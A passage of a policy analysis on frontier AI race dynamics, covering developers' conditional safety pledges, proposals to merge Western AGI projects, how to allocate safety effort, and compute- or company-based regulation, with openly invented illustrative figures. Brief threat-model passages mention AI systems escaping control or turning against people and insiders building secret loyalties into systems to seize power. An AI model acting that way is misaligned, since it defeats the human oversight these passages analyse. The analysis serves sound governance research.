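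If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high enough, racing is no longer stable, because each firm has too much to lose. At levels in between, either racing or restraint can be stable, so two firms may both hold back if each expects the other to. Restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its progress until deployment, because it could build a larger lead before its rival responded.

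The models disagree because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once and can't react afterwards. Knowledge lets a leader work out how little safety it can get away with, but no team can respond when a rival speeds up. Real developers can change course every month, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide on this point. Hidden progress is also a real problem. For example, Anthropic's partners were using Mythos Preview before any public release.

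But the model has only two firms, and it assumes that both know how dangerous their systems are. A developer that wrongly believed the danger was low would have no reason to hold back.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's old safety policy committed it to stop training a model that crossed a danger threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, the company would no longer halt a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one. Its remaining promise to delay depends largely on whether it has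 a significant lead.

The race models predict this behaviour, but a company that only wanted to sell more would give the same explanation. Anthropic also had other reasons for the change. GovAI notes that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger expensive protections or a pause. One of the people behind the change writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions had always said Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The old pledge was therefore weaker than it looked, and Anthropic's likely behaviour may have changed less than the wording suggests.

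After the break-ins in the summer of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training, although no common rule required it. This fits the simplest race model badly. Fudenberg and Koh's model can explain it more easily, because the incidents may have convinced the companies that the danger was higher than they had thought.

At least five other companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had clauses about rivals in their frameworks by October 2025. Companies revise these documents often, so an analyst should check the current wording before assuming a particular developer would relax its protections.

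Such clauses can make a careless newcomer add much more risk than it poses directly. Suppose, using invented figures, that three careful developers each have an independent 5% chance of a serious breach. The chance of at least one breach is 14%. A fourth developer with a 25% chance raises the total to 36% if the others change nothing. But if the other three relax their protections in response, and their chances rise to 15% each, the total is 54%. The newcomer has then added 40 percentage points, almost half of which come from the other developers' response.

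By contrast, OpenAI's charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI before it does, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* points out. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, a company that meant this would have an enmity close to zero towards such a rival. The promise is hard to rely on because OpenAI would have to agree that the rival was safety-conscious.

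### Calls to slow down together

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing.

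A company can sincerely want everyone to slow down while refusing to slow down alone. Bueno de Mesquita makes this point about regulation, which firms may call for because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. Critics of pacing suspect that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already ahead. Public statements are consistent with both explanations. It would be more revealing if a leading company accepted a limit that reduced its lead.

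Each company would gain by breaking a voluntary pledge to slow down. In Gan's model, when one laboratory adopts the slow pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry benefits much less than it would from a common rule. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful, and expect that if one firm credibly commits to slowing down, its competitors will slow down too.

On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but includes no penalties and no limit on speed. The accord does not test either prediction. The audits could still reduce risk by improving safety work, but Gan expects no slowdown, because each company gains as much as before from going faster. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well voluntary safety measures work over the long term.

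Antitrust law may also make it harder for competitors to agree to pause development, because such an agreement could look like an agreement to restrict output, which the law exists to prevent. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* argues that even the possibility of an investigation can discourage companies from cooperating. In 2024, Anthropic asked US regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allows.

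Even a binding American rule would not cover China. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He assumes that China's pace doesn't depend on what American developers do. If Chinese developers also fear a disaster and can see what American developers are doing, restraint on one side could make restraint on the other more likely. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to competition between the two countries, but hidden progress would be an even bigger obstacle there.

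### One Western project or several

Merging the projects would be a more drastic way to end the race. If N is 1 in Gan's formula, the prize term disappears and the laboratory requires no more in return for a month's delay than a common rule would. A merged project would also have a lot of compute, since the five US developers together used about 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone at the end of 2025.

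Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging Western AGI projects is probably harmful overall. It accepts that merging would reduce racing between Western companies. But regulation could do some of that too, and competition has benefits, since rivals examine each other's systems and may publish safety research to look responsible.

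Merging US projects into one could either ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling compute might give the US a longer lead, and so more time to pause at a critical moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal the model's weights. The US might also find it politically harder to pause a project it had created to beat China.

Forethought objects to a single project mainly because it would concentrate power. No rival would have the technical skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing, and the project would have less reason to sell its best systems to others. It would probably work closely with the US government, which would remove another independent check. Someone inside could more easily build secret loyalties into the systems or use them to seize permanent control. Forethought doubts that even a well-designed project's legal limits and outside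 oversight would hold once the project had enormous power.

A commenter on the note argued that it had missed the strongest case for merging. Building an AGI is like drawing from an urn that contains some safe systems and some that would turn against people. If attack is easier than defence, one bad draw can be fatal, even if somebody else drew a safe system three months earlier. The world should therefore make as few draws as possible, inspect each system carefully, and use any safe one to improve the contents of the urn before drawing again. This argument doesn't depend on racing, because ten unhurried projects would still make ten draws.

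The commenter extended the point to theft. Suppose spies have a 50% chance of stealing the weights from a single project. If there are three projects and the spies have only a 33% chance against each, they have a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. The figures are made up, and the 70% is calculated by treating the three attempts as independent.

A co-author of the note replied that a single good project might save the rest. It could find a reliable way to make systems safe, produce convincing evidence that standard training methods create systems that seek power, or show that careful development can be profitable. He thought such evidence would be less likely to appear if four of the five leading laboratories closed. The commenter estimated the chance that each achievement, if it happened, would meaningfully change catastrophic risk at 75% for the safety method, 30% for the evidence of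 power-seeking and 20% for the demonstration of profitability. He doubted that companies would give valuable secrets to their competitors, and had seen little sharing of safety research that was useful in products.

Having several developers makes it more likely that somebody notices a warning sign, but somebody also has to act on it. To take invented figures, suppose each of five developers independently has a 30% chance of noticing the sign in time. The chance that at least one does is 83%. If there is then a 30% chance that the others believe the warning and change course, the overall chance of a response is 25%. A single project with the same 30% chance of noticing and an 80% chance of acting would do about as well, at 24%. Anything that helps companies share warnings therefore strengthens the case for keeping several projects. One example is the 2025 pilot exercise in which OpenAI and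 Anthropic cooperated on safety testing.

The author thought the benefits of a good project would outweigh the danger from a bad one for the next few years, but conceded that this could easily reverse once AI was powerful enough to design weapons that could end the world. The commenter disagreed even about the near term. Their dispute is mostly about loss of control. A merger of Western projects would do less to prevent misuse, because developers such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek would still be free to publish their weights.

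The benefit of merging projects also depends on how similar they are. Suppose racing raises the loss-of-control risk of each of three projects from 10% to 15%, and a merger would bring it back to 10%. If the three would always fail together, merging them lowers the total risk by 5 percentage points. If they would fail independently, merging lowers it by about 29 points. A supporter of merging has to argue that the new project would increase the chance of a small group seizing permanent control by less than the merger reduces the loss-of-control risk.

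## Deciding where safety effort should go

Estimates of each project's risk can help a foundation choose between grants or a researcher choose between employers. To lower total risk as much as possible, each unit of effort should go where it removes the most risk. That may not be where the risk is largest, because extra effort may barely change a large risk. A common approach, however, is to spend most on the largest risk. Saeri and colleagues note that ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, advises organisations to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm.

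For work at a single project,

risk removed by one unit = P(A) × P(harm | A) × share of that harm the unit prevents

Here P(harm | A) combines the probabilities of breach and catastrophe, and a unit of effort might be one researcher's work for a year. The table applies the formula to an invented leader and follower.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of building the dangerous system | 50% | 10% |
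| Chance of causing harm with it | 10% | 30% |
| Risk | 5% | 3% |
| Share of that harm one unit prevents | 2% | 5% |
| Risk removed by one unit | 0.10 points | 0.15 points |

One unit of safety effort lowers the leader's chance of causing harm from 10% to 9.8%, and the follower's from 30% to 28.5%. The leader carries more risk, but the same effort removes 1.5 times as much risk at the follower.

Because the inputs are multiplied together, an error of more than a factor of 1.5 in any one of them can reverse the answer. The leader becomes the better choice if a unit of effort prevents more than 3% of the leader's harm or less than about 3.3% of the follower's, or if the follower's chance of building the system is below about 6.7%.

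The input most likely to be wrong is how much the safety effort would reduce risk. Saeri and colleagues give a rough indication for the whole industry. Their panel estimated a 21.5% chance of catastrophe, which would still be above 10% with "pragmatic mitigations", so it expected a broad package of measures to remove little more than half of the risk at best. Because this estimate covers many measures at once, an analyst can't use it to work out what one more researcher would achieve.

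A careless developer might also ignore the help. If the follower is only 50% likely to use the work, the expected benefit falls from 0.15 to 0.075 points, and the leader is the better choice. Helping the follower makes sense only if it is at least two-thirds likely to use the work.

### One grant and a whole budget

The first unit of effort usually achieves more than the twentieth. Suppose each unit removes the same percentage of the remaining risk, so the second unit at the follower removes 5% of a slightly smaller risk. After about eight units at the follower, the next unit would do as much good at the leader as at the follower.

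The best way to divide 20 units is to give about 11 to the follower and 9 to the leader, which removes 2.13 percentage points of risk. Dividing them in proportion to the original risks, as the ISO standard advises, removes 2.07 points, while giving all 20 to the leader removes only 1.66.

The proportional rule therefore works well here for someone who controls the whole budget. It works poorly for a funder with a single grant, who would give it to the leader because the leader's risk is larger, without accounting for what others have already funded.

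These figures simply add the two projects' risks together. If the same flaw would make both projects fail, fixing it at only one would achieve much less.

### Four uses of effort

People who want to reduce the risk can work inside the leading developers, or try to improve the careless and late ones. They can also develop safety methods that anyone can adopt, or build defences for when the dangerous capability has already spread.

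To compare these, suppose the total risk stays at 8% and only its distribution changes. As before, one unit of work prevents 2% of the harm from the leader or 5% of the harm from one follower. A unit spent on a shared method prevents 1.5% of the harm from every developer that adopts it. The leader adopts it, and each follower has a 50% chance of adopting it. A unit spent on defences prevents 1% of the harm from every project. All these figures are invented. The table shows how many percentage points of risk one unit removes.

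| How the 8% is distributed | Inside the leader | At one follower | Shared method | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader 7%, one follower 1% | 0.140 | 0.050 | 0.113 | 0.080 |
| Leader 5%, one follower 3% | 0.100 | 0.150 | 0.098 | 0.080 |
| Leader 2%, twelve followers 0.5% each | 0.040 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.080 |

**Work inside the leading developers** is most useful when most of the risk comes from them, as it would if loss of control requires a system more capable than anyone else's. Staff can also study unreleased models that outsiders never see. But a rich company can afford its own safety team, so a donor's money may only replace what the company would have spent anyway. Helping the leaders may also speed up the race. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), McLean interviewed 17 safety experts, some of whom counted support for the leading companies among the field's mistakes.

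The experts interviewed in 2023 and early 2024 also disagreed about where the danger lies. Four emphasised the risk of companies recklessly developing proprietary models, while one was more worried about people misusing open-source models. Adam Gleave, one of the experts, thought it was an open question whether reasonable care by a company would be enough to prevent an AI takeover. If not, raising every careless developer to the leaders' current standard would still leave much of the risk.

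**Work on careless or late developers** is most useful when one of them has a substantial chance of building the dangerous system and hasn't yet taken easy precautions, such as properly sealing a test environment, which costs little compared with training a model. With late developers, there is also more time for the work to take effect. The main obstacle is access, although anyone can test an open-weight model once it is public, and a developer may agree to testing before release, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

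**Shared methods** become more valuable as the number of developers grows, provided most developers adopt them. In the table's last row, a shared method beats defences if more than about 56% of the followers adopt it. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* suggests sharing reports of incidents and near misses, so that companies can learn from each other's mistakes, and pooling compute, so that smaller developers have enough to run thorough safety tests.

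The developers most involved in such schemes tend to be those that already do the most on safety. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reports that the three companies plan to launch their own safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. Its standards would do little about careless developers unless those developers also adopted them, and a company in a race is unlikely to adopt a method that makes its models slower or worse. If many developers did adopt the same method, a hidden flaw in it could cause failures at many of them.

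**Defences** lower the chance that a breach becomes a catastrophe, whichever project caused it, including secret projects that no analyst has listed. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling which systems people build becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. The paper recommends also reducing the harm that a capability does at a given level of spread.

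### The adaptation buffer

Defences take time to build, and the delay before a capability spreads provides some of that time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this delay the *adaptation buffer*. It lasts from a capability's first appearance in the leading models until the capability is widely available. During this time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

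Toner bases her argument on the falling cost of reaching any fixed level of capability. She imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Trying to keep a dangerous AI capability away from criminals forever would likewise become more intrusive and less effective every year.

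The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that controlling nuclear weapons has taken an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, even though inspectors could focus on enriched uranium.

Toner sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the spread for a limited time, for instance by keeping new models closed at first. Evaluators can also predict a dangerous capability before it arrives, which starts the preparations earlier. The time available is then

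time to prepare = warning before the capability appears + lag before it spreads

With the recent hacking lag of four to seven months and three months' warning from evaluators, defenders would have seven to ten months.

Suppose an 18-month programme to protect hospitals and power companies steadily reduces the chance that a major attack becomes a catastrophe from 5% to 2%. If the capability spreads after six months, the programme is a third finished and the chance is 4%. If it spreads after 12 months, the chance is 3%. A nine-month version of the programme would bring the chance down to 3% within six months, so paying for faster work can reduce the risk as much as delaying the spread for longer.

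To defend against cyberattacks, Toner suggests helping operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, building the best AI models into defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover. Against biological attacks, her ideas include screening orders for DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, improving disease monitoring, and developing vaccines and antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. She offers these only as a sketch, since she isn't an expert in either field.

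The buffer may still be too short. Toner says somebody could discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving almost no lag. She also limits her argument to misuse and is much less confident that adaptation would work against systems that escape human control. An analyst should therefore compare the four uses separately for misuse and loss of control, with a smaller figure for defences against loss of control.

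### Where the researchers and the money are

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff worked on AI safety that year, up from about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance or advocacy. The technical figure includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta, together about 15% of the technical total. Another 50 were at AISI and 31 at METR. The list has no entry for xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer, though it includes a group of ten at Peking University.

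The author estimated each group's size from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, and counted only people working full time on technical safety. The true number is probably higher. One commenter pointed out that the author had revised the figures for earlier years upwards and suggested that, if the pattern held, the current total should be 50 to 100% higher. A change in how the author modelled each organisation's growth explains part of the revision.

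A later count by the data firm Glass.ai used a broader definition of safety staff. It searched public sources on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, and found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4%. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to* reports that these included people who protect users' mental health, temporary fellows, and participants in schemes that pay outsiders to find bugs. Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, about three times as many as the narrower count found. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called the estimates too low but wouldn't provide their own.

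Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, an unsigned summary of the same research, puts about 200 of the 373 at OpenAI and only two or three at xAI. If that is roughly right, one more safety researcher might achieve far more at xAI than at OpenAI, because xAI probably has more basic work left to do. But xAI would have to hire the researcher and act on their advice, and a company with such a small safety team may not want to.

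The evidence on money is much worse. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Research & Resources*, in a summary written by a language model, claims that safety gets $150 million to $400 million a year and that work on making AI more capable gets 10,000 times as much. That would put spending on capabilities at $1.5 trillion to $4 trillion a year, more than the roughly $1 trillion that the world was spending on AI data centres and chips in 2026. Even the safety funding range is too uncertain for precise decisions, and it doesn't show how much goes to each of the four uses.

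The people building defences are hard to count because many work in hospitals, banks and power companies. *Unmitigated* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) looked instead at whether large companies mention AI risks in public. Using documents from 200 companies, it estimated that 62% of the world's 1,000 largest acknowledged none (95% confidence interval 54 to 70%). This is weak evidence of inaction, since a bank can strengthen its computer security without mentioning AI. But the finding gives little reason to think companies are already using the adaptation buffer well.

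### Rules based on compute or on company size

A regulator also has limited staff. With 40 inspectors, it could assign five to each of eight developers, but only one to every two developers if there were 80. If a rule covers more developers, the regulator must therefore give each one less attention, unless it can hire more inspectors.

Many proposed and existing laws select projects by training compute. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains why. Compute is strongly correlated with capability for a given type of model, and it is fairly easy to define and measure. A high threshold also exempts small developers automatically.

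Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that training compute is becoming a worse guide. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That month OpenAI previewed o1 and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Giving such a model more time to work on a problem can improve its answers without adding any training compute.

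Lawmakers also have to decide what counts as training. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed run from a saved copy. Two states with the same threshold could treat these cases differently, and a company near the threshold would have a reason to choose the counting method that kept it below.

A fixed threshold will also cover more and more models far from the frontier. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that more than 200 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030.

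Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large companies rather than individual models. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a rule can address dangers that don't depend on any single model, such as spies stealing a secret training method or an employee sabotaging a safety system. The companies at the frontier also change more slowly than their models, so lawmakers wouldn't need to update the rule as often.

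A rule could be based directly on dangerous behaviour instead of either measure, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers would then have a reason to avoid looking for such behaviour, because finding it would bring them under the law.

The table shows how three single tests would treat some invented projects.

| Project | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $1 billion in research spending |
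|---|---|---|---|
| Large company, very large training run | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Large company, small but capable model | Missed | Covered | Covered |
| Rich start-up with no sales, very large training run | Covered | Missed | Covered if it spends enough |
| Small company with an unusually efficient method | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| A few people altering downloaded weights | Missed | Missed | Missed |

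Safe Superintelligence has billions of dollars but so far no product, so it could train a very powerful system without meeting a revenue threshold. A compute threshold of 10^26 operations would miss Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which came close to GPT-5 with an estimated 6% of that amount.

An Illinois law that takes effect in January 2027 combines both tests. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law requires annual independent audits, starting in 2028, for any developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliated companies. Because a developer must meet both conditions, the audit requirement misses every project that either test alone would miss.

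Developers that pass the compute threshold but not the revenue one must still publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California and New York use the same two thresholds, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), although New York also requires compute costs above $100 million for a model to count. Neither state requires the independent audits.

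The Illinois law sensibly bars auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and requires developers to regularly give the state confidential summaries of any risk assessments about their internal use of frontier models. But the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to need an audit, so the law will probably work mainly by exposing poor practices to the public.

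Public disclosure can change what companies do. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that after Britain required listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European competitors. The effect on AI companies could be much smaller, because outsiders can measure emissions far more easily than the chance of a breach.

If most of the risk is at a few leading companies, rules based on company size can cover nearly all of it and leave inspectors enough time to examine each company properly. If a moderate number of companies behind the leaders are also dangerous, lower size thresholds would help. None of these rules would do much about criminals who alter a model on their own computers. Spending the same public money on defences would probably do more to reduce that danger.

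### Choosing when the numbers are weak

For close decisions, these inputs are largely too uncertain to guide spending. The comparison between the leader and the follower uses six inputs. If their errors are independent and each input has a 90% chance of being within a factor of two of the true value, the follower is the better choice with a probability of only about 65%. If the range is a factor of three, that probability falls to 60%.

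Larger estimated differences are much more reliable. If effort at the follower looked ten times as useful instead of one and a half times, the probability that it was the better choice would rise to about 99% in the first case and 92% in the second. Poor estimates can therefore be enough to rule out some bad choices, even when they aren't good enough to identify the best one. For example, if the 8% risk were spread evenly over 40 projects, one unit of effort on defences would remove eight times as much risk as one unit at a single project.

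An analyst can also look for choices that do reasonably well wherever the risk is. In the earlier table of four uses, the shared method is never the best option, but it always removes at least 65% as much risk as the best one. Working at one follower can remove as little as 31% as much. Dividing the money equally among all four uses removes 68% to 71% as much as the best choice in every row, so a funder who has no idea where the risk is can still avoid a very bad result.

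The shared method's steady performance depends on how well it works. If it prevented 0.75% of the harm at each developer instead of 1.5%, it would remove only a third to a half as much risk as the best choice. The equal division is less vulnerable to overestimating how well one use works, because each use gets only a quarter of the money.

Some defences are worth funding even if the estimates of AI risk are far too high. Better disease monitoring also helps against natural epidemics, and fixing security flaws in software also protects against ordinary criminals. Work that gives one developer a faster or more capable model is harder to justify when the estimates are uncertain, because it could increase the total risk if the safety benefits turned out to be small.

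Funders can also pay to improve the weakest input. Suppose work at the follower is equally likely to prevent 1% or 9% of its harm, so the average is still 5%. A funder who sends the money there without knowing which figure is right removes 0.15 points per unit on average. A funder who could find out first would send the money to the leader if the figure were 1%, removing 0.10 points, and to the follower if it were 9%, removing 0.27. The average would rise to 0.185 points, an improvement of almost a quarter. A small pilot could provide some of that information if the same testers attacked the follower's safeguards before and after the work.
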